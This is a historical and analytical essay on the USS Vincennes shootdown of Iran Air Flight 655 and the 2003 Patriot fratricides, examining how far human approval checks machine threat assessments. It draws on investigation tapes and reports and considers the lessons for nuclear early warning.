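# The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as evidence about human control of nuclear warning

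## What human approval means in air defence and missile warning

In the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, American air-defence crews destroyed three aircraft that posed them no threat. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system that joins a ship's radar, computers and weapons. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. These two shootdowns were fratricide, the military term for firing on one's own or allied forces. In all three cases a person held engagement authority, the formal right to order or permit firing.

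Many people have concluded from these losses that a person's approval adds little protection once a machine has assessed something as a threat. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton wrote that the Patriot soldiers were "not in a position to question what the weapon's sensors were telling them". Atherton also quoted the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, which said in a 2019 report that the operator who fired on the F/A-18 approved the machine's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". If the conclusion holds in general, it should also hold for nuclear warning, where duty officers have minutes to judge a computer's report of incoming missiles.

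Whether the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns are good evidence about human control of nuclear warning depends a good deal on what the machine had assessed and what the person was approving. Aegis and Patriot divide the work between machine and operator in different ways.

### From radar echo to missile

A single radar echo, or return, carries little information. When successive returns line up as the path of one moving object, the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, altitude and label. Crews and computers refer to each track by number. Two judgments follow, and they are easily confused. Classification puts the object in a category, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). Identification determines whether the track is friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. Then somebody has to decide whether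 to fire under the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a unit may do so.

*The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes the Aegis sequence in four stages. First, the radar detects an object. Second, a group of computers called Command and Decision merges the data from several sensors into one track file. Third, operators select a weapon while another computer calculates the timing and point of interception. Fourth, fire-control radar guides the missile in flight. The sequence has no separate stage for identifying whose aircraft it is. In 1988 that job fell to the crew. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft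 it was tracking. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

The crew did have measurements. An operator who "hooked" a track saw its course, speed, altitude, bearing and range on his own console, along with any reply the aircraft had given to a radio query. An identification supervisor made those queries and announced the results over an internal voice circuit, and other operators called out range and altitude the same way. A senior air-warfare officer sitting beside the captain was supposed to weigh all this and advise him. The captain made the decision and turned a firing key. A missile supervisor confirmed the order aloud before pressing the button that authorised launch.

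The large screens in front of the captain showed each track as a symbol, to which an operator could attach a typed label of up to 24 characters. A sailor's guess about an aircraft's type could therefore appear beside the radar data. The large screens could not show real-time altitude, which appeared only on the small consoles.

Aegis can also act with much less human involvement. *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, describes it as the Navy's first system that could react fully automatically to intense air attack. Operators prepare for this with "doctrine statements", which set the conditions a target must meet before the programs take a given action. However, a person gave the order to launch the missiles that hit Flight 655.

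A Patriot battery is land-based and has a radar, a control station in a truck and up to eight launchers. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, lists classification and identification among the radar set's functions, along with detection and tracking. The computer in the control station processes the track, and the target is then labelled unknown, friendly or hostile. Once a target is labelled hostile, the battery may engage it. The computer sends the launch command, the radar picks up the departing missile, and a two-way data link steers the missile until its own seeker finds the target. At the battalion command post above the batteries, a tactical director and an assistant monitor the status of every battery from two consoles.

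*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes an engagement cycle in which people act late. The radar first detects and classifies the object. People then add outside information and context, judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether to fire. They can still abort the missile in flight. A Patriot operator therefore starts from a category assigned by a computer, whereas the operators on the Vincennes started from numbers and could get a label like "fighter" only from a shipmate.

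### Identification friend or foe

Both systems use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, describes how IFF works. An interrogator, usually connected to a radar, transmits the query on 1,030 megahertz. A transponder that recognises it replies on 1,090 megahertz, and the reply appears on the display near the matching radar target. The military modes differ in who uses them and in how much a reply proves.

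| Mode | Content of the reply | Users | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General or mission code, one of 32 | Military | No |
| 2 | Code for one particular aircraft or ship, one of 4,096 | Military | No |
| 3/A | Air traffic control code, one of 4,096 | Military and civil | No |
| 4 | Friendly status only | Military | Yes |

Mode C reports altitude. Replies in modes 1, 2, 3/A and C contain nothing that identifies their mode. The interrogator can sort them only because it records which mode it has just queried.

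A valid Mode 4 reply to an IFF query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy would need the cryptographic key to send one, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile. Airliners do not carry Mode 4, a friendly transponder may have failed, and a battery may lack the codes it needs to query in another mode. Crews following the Navy manual nonetheless assign the class "unknown" or "hostile" to an aircraft that does not respond. A civil reply does not prove that an aircraft is civilian either. The investigators of the Vincennes case noted that Iranian military aircraft had used all three unencrypted modes and had at times followed commercial air routes.

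Engineers have since worked on the problem of aircraft that don't answer identification queries. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a successor to Mode 4. Mode 5 includes a last query before weapon release, which can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. The testers found that Patriot and Aegis both needed improvement in how they used it.

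### Patriot's two operating modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A separate setting determines whether the operator or the computer identifies each detected object.

Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ more than their names suggest. Hawley regards semi-automatic mode as a modest step beyond the earlier Hawk missile system, with a person still in the loop. A contractor's engineer told him that the control logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, the American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s, which ran the battle largely by itself once someone had authorised it. The mode Patriot inherited is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of stopping it. Hawley calls the logic "brittle" because it handles ambiguous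 situations badly, and these are common in the crowded lower air where Patriot works. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode at all.

Ballistic missiles changed that, because they arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. The Army's later manual, as Brookings reports it, lets crews engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, with a person deciding whether and when to fire. Crews can choose either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The rule is sensible, but it makes the amount of human control over a track depend on how the track is classified. If the computer misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, the operator gets a wrong label and, quite possibly, a weaker check on it.

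### When approval is a real check

A simple formula helps to pin down what approval contributes. For any track that someone or something has assessed as a threat:

P(wrongful firing) = P(wrong assessment) × P(approval, given a wrong assessment)

Requiring approval can reduce only the second term, the chance that a person approves a wrong assessment. A low chance is not enough, because a crew that refuses half of all assessments, right or wrong, will also refuse half of the errors. Approval is a useful check only if the person approves wrong assessments much less often than correct ones. Human control is nominal when a person must approve an action but is hardly less likely to do so when the assessment is wrong.

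Take 1,000 tracks assessed as hostile, of which 100 are in fact harmless. All the numbers here are invented.

| Crew | Approves correct assessments | Approves wrong assessments | Wrongful firings | Real threats let through | Share of firings that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | 95 | 9 | 9.6% |
| B | 95% | 10% | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |

With no human in the system, 10% of firings would be wrongful. Crew A barely improves on that, so its control is nominal. Crew C makes nearly half as many wrongful firings as crew A, but a coin toss would do as well, and it lets through 450 attackers. Only crew B provides a real check. Approval multiplies the odds that a firing is wrongful by the approval rate for non-attackers divided by the approval rate for attackers. For crew B, the odds start at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, and the ratio is 10/95, which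 lowers them to about 1 to 86. For crew A, the ratio is 0.96.

The formula is the same whether a computer or a petty officer made the assessment. It also fits automatic mode, if "approval" there means failing to stop the launch in time. Even a conscientious operator who has ten seconds and no second source of information will approve nearly every assessment, right or wrong.

Shootdowns alone cannot show how often crews approve wrong assessments. In each of the three losses, the assessment was wrong and the firing went ahead, but wrong assessments that crews reject often go unreported. Hawley counts two fratricides among 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war. That is an alarming share of firings, but calculating the rate at which crews approved wrong assessments would also require knowing how many they rejected.

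Nuclear early warning is the sensors, computers and staff that detect a possible missile attack and report it to those who decide on a response. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, ground radars track the missiles later in flight, and duty officers judge whether the attack is real before a national leader is told. These officers approve a report, whereas an air-defence crew approves a shot. The formula also applies to warning if "confirmation" replaces "approval" and a false warning replaces the wrongful firing, but the stakes are different. Hawley thought near-autonomy a reasonable choice for Safeguard, whose task was to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when tolerance for risk would be very high. A defensive system that fires at nothing wastes interceptors, but a false warning could start a nuclear war if a leader believes it.

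### Four ways for the check to fail

The three shootdowns contain at least four distinct errors, and the common claim describes only one of them well.

An operator can accept a wrong machine classification, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, and the aircraft met them as it descended towards its base. It gave no IFF reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and to trust the system. This seems to be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, although the crew had so little other information that it is unclear what checking they could have done.

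People can also misread correct machine data. The Vincennes's recordings show that the Airbus was climbing until the missiles hit it, but an operator told his superiors that it was descending. His own console should have displayed the climb.

Operators can also mistake a colleague's guess for system data. Aboard the Vincennes, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14, another operator put "F-14" on the large screen, and much of the air-warfare team then treated the label as settled. The senior air-warfare officer relayed reports of a descent to the captain without looking at his own console. U.S. Department of Defense investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer system's data.

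Finally, someone can give an order without noticing a machine setting that changes its effect. According to Hawley, after the Tornado's loss commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, to get a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a track for an object that didn't exist, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F/A-18. In this account nobody decided to fire, which is hard to reconcile with the Center for Naval Analyses' version, in which an operator showed poor judgment by approving a recommendation to fire.

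These errors enter the formula at different places. Accepting a wrong classification raises the chance of approval given a wrong assessment. Misreading the altitude or wrongly guessing the aircraft type makes the assessment wrong even when the machine's data are correct. The order to the launchers bypassed approval altogether. Fixing one of these errors may make another worse. Teaching crews to distrust the machine might have saved the Tornado, but on the Vincennes it would have led the captain further away from the most accurate information on his ship.

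## What the recordings show about Iran Air Flight 655

The finding that the Vincennes's crew misread correct data depends mostly on the ship's magnetic tapes. On the day of the shootdown, General George Crist, head of US Central Command, appointed his director of policy and plans, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, to investigate, so the command was in effect examining itself. Fogarty held formal hearings in Bahrain from 13 to 19 July and reported on 28 July. Crist and Admiral Crowe each added an endorsement, but they disagreed about what had mattered. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the result on 19 August.

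### Tapes and testimony

The tapes held data from the radar, the Command and Decision computers and the weapons control computers. Analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, thought the tapes were as good as any they had worked with. They could reconstruct, second by second, the position, speed and IFF replies of every aircraft the ship was tracking. They could also tell which buttons the Command and Decision operators had pressed and what figures their readouts had shown. U.S. Department of Defense investigators then compared the witnesses' statements with this timeline. The statements differed from it so much that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist.

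The altitude evidence is strong because it comes from two instruments. The ship's radar measured the airliner's altitude, and the airliner's transponder reported it. Both readings rose continuously. The last transponder reading was 12,900 feet, and the radar reading three seconds later, when the missiles hit, was 13,500 feet. Witnesses aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also remembered a climbing aircraft with a civil code.

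The tapes have the least information about the people who mattered most: the captain, the senior air-warfare officer and the tactical action officer. Analysts could extract nothing from the display system that served these three, so nobody can establish which tracks they had selected or what they were looking at. The voice record has a similar gap. A later, less redacted U.S. Department of Defense release lists the radio circuits that the ship was recording, and the list does not include the internal circuits on which the crew passed reports to each other. We know the Airbus's altitude second by second, but what the crew said to each other about it comes largely from memory, and the investigators had to estimate when some of it was said.

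The Pentagon published a censored, 53-page version of the report in August 1988, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The censors removed a standing order that explains why the aircraft was first labeled hostile. They also removed the crew's belief that an early F-14 report had come from the ship's signals-intelligence room, which denied making it, and the ship's position. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, states that the Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters. Crowe had told the press that it was in international waters, but later admitted that this was wrong.

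### From take-off to interception

Iranian boats had fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter (about ten rounds ahead of it, by Cox's account), and Captain Will Rogers went after them at full speed. The rules of engagement allowed a ship to enter Iranian waters only to pursue an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Cox considers the Vincennes's entry a violation of standing orders. The ship opened fire at 0643Z (Greenwich time), four minutes before Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

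The table compares the recorded data with what the crew said at the time or told investigators afterwards. Ranges are in nautical miles from the ship. The figures for 0649Z come from the ship's radio warning.

| Time (Z) | Range | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | What the crew did, reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | – | Track labelled "unknown, assumed enemy"; some recall hearing "F-14" or "possible F-4" |
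| 0648 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | Identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 0649 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First radio warning |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | Identification supervisor announces a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | 353 | Ship states its intention to fire at 20 miles; "possible COMAIR" |
| 0652 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Captain holds fire; one operator recalls a descent starting between 25 and 20 miles |
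| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Two men recall about 7,700 or 7,800 feet near this point |
| 0654:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 380 | Reports of falling altitude; captain turns the key at 0654:05 |
| 0654:22 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | Missiles leave; several recall 6,000 to 8,000 feet |
| 0654:43 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | Missiles hit; the ship later reports 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

An operator applied the first hostile label as the track crossed the coast, before anybody had evidence about this particular aircraft. The operator was following a task force order to label every track originating in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The rules of engagement, in the U.S. Department of Defense's fuller text, separately required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Crist later moved to correct the labelling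 order. The label did not come from Aegis, whose automatic rule for marking tracks as assumed enemies covered objects above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

The F-14 report came at 0650Z, as conditions in the combat centre worsened. A round jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear and heeled 32 degrees, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

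At 0651Z the senior air-warfare officer on the Vincennes told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that the crew intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed, but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. He had no working data link, so he relied entirely on the crew's reports when he gave his approval.

In the same minute, somebody in the combat centre saw that the aircraft was climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and called "possible COMAIR" (Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft) to the captain and the senior air-warfare officer. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. Crowe noted that nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

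The radio warnings were poorly suited to reaching an airliner. About half went out on the military distress frequency, and three of those addressed the aircraft as an Iranian fighter, one of them as an F-14. The warnings on the civil distress frequency gave a course, speed and position, and a busy pilot would have had to work out from these that he was being called. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to that frequency anyway, given the workload of take-off. Fogarty counted nine warnings from the Vincennes, Cox counts ten, and Carlucci spoke of 12 challenges. Fogarty proposed that future warnings begin with the transponder code of the aircraft being called. The Vincennes had held Flight 655's code since the first minute.

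These broadcasts are also useful evidence because, unlike the talk inside the combat centre, they went out on circuits that the ship recorded. The two radio operators aboard read out altitudes of 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, correctly telling the aircraft that it was climbing.

Captain Rogers did not fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Less had given permission and the senior air-warfare officer had asked to engage, but by Crist's account Rogers waited because the ship had picked up no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. He ordered the fire-control radar onto the aircraft instead. A fighter's warning receiver might have prompted its pilot to react. The aircraft did not react, as one would expect of an Airbus, since airliners normally carry no such receiver. At the aircraft's speed the delay lasted about 80 seconds.

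Late in that interval, when the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator began reporting that its altitude was falling. Crowe put the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Fogarty concluded that the ranges and altitudes passed to the captain had been correct until then. The radio operator was starting another warning on the civil frequency when the missiles launched, and the recording of that circuit caught the sound.

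### The first public account

Less than half an hour after the launch, the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. At 1630Z, when the task force already knew that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai, the ship reported again that its target had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots with a military IFF code. Crowe's first statements to the press closely matched these reports. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, lists his statements beside Fogarty's findings. The right-hand column here uses the figures from the tapes and the inquiry.

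| Point | Crowe's first account | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | About 440 mph (383 knots) |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 13,500 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside it, 3.35 nautical miles from the centreline |
| Transponder | Indications of an F-14 | A civil code only |

All four errors made the aircraft look more like an attacker. Crowe's "over 500" is probably the ship's figure of 445 knots converted to miles per hour, which is 512. Fogarty traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the height of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missiles hit. If the ship had carried no recorder, investigators would have had to weigh a largely consistent story from the Vincennes's crew against the accounts of a few witnesses on one frigate.

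### How an airliner acquired the label "F-14"

The identification supervisor had two ways of seeing IFF replies. The Aegis computers queried air tracks once a minute and attached any reply to the track. For Flight 655 they recorded Mode 3 code 6760 throughout and no reply in the military Mode 2. He also had a remote control indicator, a separate unit that let him query a chosen area. Replies on that unit did not always belong to a track in the system.

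To use the unit, he hooked the Airbus's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, which placed a read-gate over the airfield. The read-gate is the window of distance from which the unit accepts replies. It did not follow the symbol, and an operator had to move it by hand. According to the U.S. Department of Defense analysis, he left the track hooked for almost 90 seconds. By 0649Z the Airbus was seven miles closer to the ship, and the gate was still near the runway.

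A ship would normally struggle to detect an aircraft parked on an airfield more than 40 miles away. On 3 July, however, layers of air close to the sea were trapping radio waves and carrying them unusually far, an effect called ducting. A parked military aircraft could therefore have answered the ship's query, and its reply would have fallen inside the gate and looked like a reply from the Airbus. Fogarty named a C-130 transport, an F-4 and an F-14 as possible sources. Cox thinks an F-14 on the ground is the most likely. If so, the reply did come from a fighter, and the only mistake was to attribute it to the Airbus.

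The supervisor saw a Mode 2 reply with code 1100, which Iranian F-14s used, according to the ship's intelligence. He announced a possible F-14 to all stations. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen, and the senior air-warfare officer passed the identification up to Less. Within about a minute, everyone looking at the screen could see the label, but nothing on it showed that it came from a single reading.

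The read-gate explanation is a good inference, but Crist wrote that nobody could verify the source of the signal. The explanation may also be incomplete. Several men remembered reports of an F-14 or F-4 from as early as 0647Z, before the supervisor announced any code, and some of them attributed these reports to the signals-intelligence room. If they remembered correctly, the IFF reading confirmed a suspicion that was already circulating, and nobody has traced where that suspicion began. But they may have misremembered. The identification supervisor and at least two others reported a Mode 3 code of 6675, which is not on the tapes, and one of them said he had seen the military code on a readout that could not have shown it.

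The crew had a chance to catch the error. The identification supervisor looked up the airline schedule when the track first appeared, but did not find the flight. Cox blames the darkness of the combat centre, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The schedule had reached the ships only five days earlier. The crew also had reason to expect an F-14. At least one had moved to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown a patrol from there every day since. But Flight 655 was a regular service that flew every Tuesday and Sunday, and 3 July was a Sunday.

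Crowe was right that the sensor data were accurate, but the equipment contributed to the mistake. If the indicator's gate stays behind when its target moves, an operator can easily mistake another aircraft's reply for the target's. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to lock the gate to the hooked track.

### The time available

About 3 minutes 40 seconds passed between Captain Rogers's first awareness of the aircraft as a possible threat and his decision to fire at 0654:05. That puts his first awareness at roughly 0650:25, the minute of the F-14 announcement. This fits Crist's account, in which the first thing Rogers heard about the track was that an F-14 was closing and not answering. He never had to assess the aircraft before it had been labelled an F-14. He was also fighting the boats for most of the time that followed, and Crist estimated that he really had less than a minute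 to decide.

Rogers had arranged his team so that he could divide his attention in this way. His best air-warfare officer sat beside him, filtered the air picture and made recommendations. That officer's usual post, coordinating the ship's own air defence, therefore went to a man who had not finished qualifying for it. The senior officer also had to talk to the task force by radio about both battles. Fogarty thought this extra job left that officer less able to assess the aircraft for himself, and Crist wrote that the weaker coordinator had deprived the captain of a second check.

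Crist wrote that the senior officer would have seen that the reports of a descent were wrong if he had glanced at his own readout. The officer explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. Crist's criticism is probably fair, but it assumes that the officer had the Airbus selected, or could have selected it in a second or two, and his console is among those with no surviving record. Crist issued the officer a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and Carlucci agreed.

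The officer deferred to shipmates, treating what a petty officer said as too reliable to need checking, much as the Patriot crews are said to have treated their computer.

### The assessment aboard USS Sides

The crew of the frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft with a less capable radar and identified it correctly. One operator read a Mode 3 code and an altitude of 7,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was a "Haj flight", the crews' nickname for this regular service. He and a shipmate said they told their tactical action officer, but the officer did not recall hearing it. By 0653Z, men in the frigate's combat centre were shouting about a commercial aircraft.

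The frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, had heard the Vincennes call the track an F-14 but judged that it was not a threat. It was not going to pass close to his ship, it emitted no fighter radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and airliners had flown this way before. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. According to Cox, Carlson did not send his assessment to the Vincennes because he assumed that its crew had a better picture from Aegis than he did.

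Carlson correctly believed that Aegis had an excellent picture of the situation, but he wrongly assumed that the men using it had the same picture. Because he trusted the system, he did not pass his own correct judgment to the Vincennes, even though Rogers had tactical control of the Sides and a radio link to it.

The comparison with the Vincennes is not quite fair, because Carlson was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was passing his ship, whereas it was flying straight at Rogers's. Carlson's crew were not better witnesses, either. His tactical action officer remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots during a minute when the tapes recorded it at 2,500 feet and 232 knots. Still, the Sides shows that a crew could hear the F-14 label, check ordinary radar and IFF data, and reject the label in the time available.

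### Whether the errors changed the outcome

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe had the same evidence but disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought that a captain relying on the system's data alone might not have fired. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, telling reporters that the errors did not change the picture decisively "even cumulatively", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Carlucci spoke of a "sense of inexorability".

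Taking the errors one by one, Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the track would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The absence of a military IFF code would have proved little, since Iranian F-4s had sent no code at all when they threatened American ships on 18 April. An attacker might well hide in an air corridor. The report of a descent came in the last half minute, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have dived to attack. The captain still faced an aircraft from a military airfield that was closing steadily in the middle of a battle and ignoring every warning, and Crowe wrote that "the proof never came" that it was harmless.

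Each step of the argument is reasonable, but it leaves out how weak the remaining evidence was. Evidence should raise suspicion of an attack only to the extent that an attacker is more likely than an airliner to produce it. An airliner bound for Dubai would also have taken off from Bandar Abbas, which served both military and civilian aircraft. It would also have flown towards the Vincennes, because by 0654Z the ship was one mile from the centreline of the airway. The aircraft's silence was weak evidence too, because the task force had advised arriving ships in a briefing that on the military distress frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". Mainly the IFF code and the change in altitude could distinguish an airliner from a fighter beginning an attack, and the crew had got both wrong. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft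 had no hostile intent.

Rogers's behaviour is also evidence that the shootdown was not inevitable. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because one piece of evidence was missing, so he was still weighing the evidence. By the time he turned the key, the aircraft was about eight miles closer and he had heard that it was diving. Nobody can tell how much each change affected his decision. Crowe is probably right that correcting the altitude alone, so late, might not have saved the aircraft. But a captain who had heard from the start that the aircraft was climbing, transmitting a civil code and flying on the Dubai airway would probably have been less likely to fire.

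Crowe and Fogarty disagreed partly about the burden of proof. Crowe held that an aircraft assumed to be hostile remained so until evidence showed otherwise. On that view, the captain would have approved the firing whether or not the data reaching him were correct, and his control would have been nominal because of that presumption and the shortage of time. On Fogarty's view, a person could have stopped the firing if he had looked at what the computer had recorded.

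## Why the Vincennes crew misread correct data

Admiral Crowe doubted that the crew's errors had changed the outcome, but he called the report that the aircraft was descending "by far the most puzzling" of them. Fogarty had a reasonable explanation for the F-14 label but a weaker one for the altitude error. The tactical information coordinator, the petty officer whose reports were the most influential, remembered the aircraft being at 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, and the tapes show the same altitude. Within about half a minute he was reporting that it was diving, although his console should have shown it climbing. Three other men supported him, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached the conclusion independently.

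Later writers have looked for the cause in the crew's psychology, the way the computers numbered tracks, the displays and the captain's conduct. More than one could be right, because they do not all explain the same thing. For instance, the captain's conduct may explain why he had so little time, but not why somebody read a rising altitude as a falling one.

### Scenario fulfilment

The Navy psychiatrist and physiologist Fogarty called in reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. They proposed scenario fulfilment, in which a person unconsciously distorts evidence to fit an event he expects. U.S. Department of Defense investigators applied the idea mainly to the coordinator. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. When someone announced a military IFF code, he became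 convinced that the track was an F-14. An F-14 that ignored warnings and flew straight at the ship could be expected to dive on it, so he perceived a dive.

Some of the evidence fits. The coordinator queried the aircraft again after the F-14 announcement and got only a civilian reply, but he kept to his view. He also thought the officer running the ship's own air defence was weak and inexperienced, and began to act as a leader himself. He broke into the command circuit at "every open shot" so that his superiors would not forget the aircraft while they fought the boats. Witnesses said he was yelling by the end.

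The distortion theory rests on little more than the mismatch it is meant to explain. Fogarty wrote only that distortion "may have played a major role". Other men who had also heard that the track was an F-14 read its altitude correctly. One of them, the operator broadcasting on the military distress frequency, addressed the aircraft as an Iranian fighter at 0651Z and again at 0652Z, giving its altitude as 7,000 and then 9,000 feet. Both figures match the tapes. Yet he later told investigators that it had reached 12,000 feet at 25 miles and then started down. He also remembered 7,800 feet at 10 miles, a figure he said he could not get out of his mind. His recollection conflicts with his own broadcasts, so at least some of the distortion probably entered the men's memories afterwards, too late to have influenced the captain.

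Fogarty also recorded a simpler possibility. The coordinator may have swapped range and altitude, either by misreading his display or by calling out ranges without labeling them, so that his listeners took them for altitudes. The numbers make this plausible. When the aircraft was 12 miles away, its altitude was 12,370 feet, so the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were both about 12. The range then fell to 11, 10 and 9. Anyone who took those figures for thousands of feet would have perceived a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate General Crist gave for the reported dive. This also fits the coordinator's memory that the altitude stayed at 11,000 feet between 15 and 11 miles and was 10,000 feet at 10 miles.

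The crew's voice circuit would also have made such a slip hard to catch. The Navy meant it for a handful of senior positions, but several other operators had plugged into it. The circuit deteriorated, apparently under the load, and the crew had to switch between two channels. They knew the standard procedure for addressing one another but did not always use it.

A swap does not explain why some men remembered a descent beginning 20 miles out or more. It also does not explain the altitudes near 7,800 feet, though these may come from the falling wreck. It is compatible with scenario fulfilment, since a crew expecting a dive would be less likely to question a report of one. But a swap requires only a common kind of slip, and it predicts the actual numbers.

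### The two aircraft numbered 4474

A third explanation is that someone read data from a different aircraft, which really was descending. Dotterway (1992) set out this account in a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, based on interviews with Captain Rogers. It depends on how ships share tracks. A data link passes each ship's tracks to the others, and each ship has its own block of track numbers, which for the Vincennes was 4400 to 4576. According to Rogers, the mix-up happened in four steps.

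1. The Vincennes and the frigate Sides detected the airliner almost simultaneously. The Vincennes numbered it 4474. The Sides gave it 4130, a number from the wrong block, then dropped off the link and came back calling it 4131.
2. Aegis worked out that both ships were reporting the same aircraft and adopted 4131 for it. The number 4474 became free, and nothing alerted the operators to the change.
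3. In the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer USS Spruance happened to assign 4474 to an A-6, an American carrier-based attack aircraft. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then joined the Vincennes's link and brought the A-6's track with it.
4. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol. He answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

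Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, presents a shorter version as established fact. In his account, the computer reassigned track number 4474 to a Navy jet descending towards its carrier, and the answer Rogers received correctly described that jet rather than the airliner. Cox cites no record of the exchange beyond Fogarty's report and a 2012 history of the American conflict with Iran.

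The tapes confirm that the Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474 and that the track number later became 4131. They also show that an operator at a fire-control console selected 4474 for five seconds at 0652Z, the minute in which the airliner came within 20 miles. At that time, the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east.

| Source | Time (Z) | Altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) |
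|---|---|---|---|
| Tapes: Flight 655 | 0652 | 10,000 | 360 |
| Tapes: distant track 4474 | 0652 | 11,900 | 448 |
| Answer as Rogers remembered it | about 0652 | 12,000, descending | 459 |
| Radio operator's recollection | 0653 | 7,800 | 450 |
| Identification supervisor's recollection | 0654 | 7,800, descending | 445 |

The speeds that two of the crew remembered are the best evidence for the theory that the crew mistook a distant aircraft's data for the airliner's. Both speeds were within three knots of the distant aircraft's, while the tapes never show the airliner above 385 knots. If the men had only imagined an attack, they might have remembered any high speed. However, the two memories may not be independent. The ship's report on the evening of the shootdown gave the speed as 445 knots, and the men could have taken the figure from the report or from each other.

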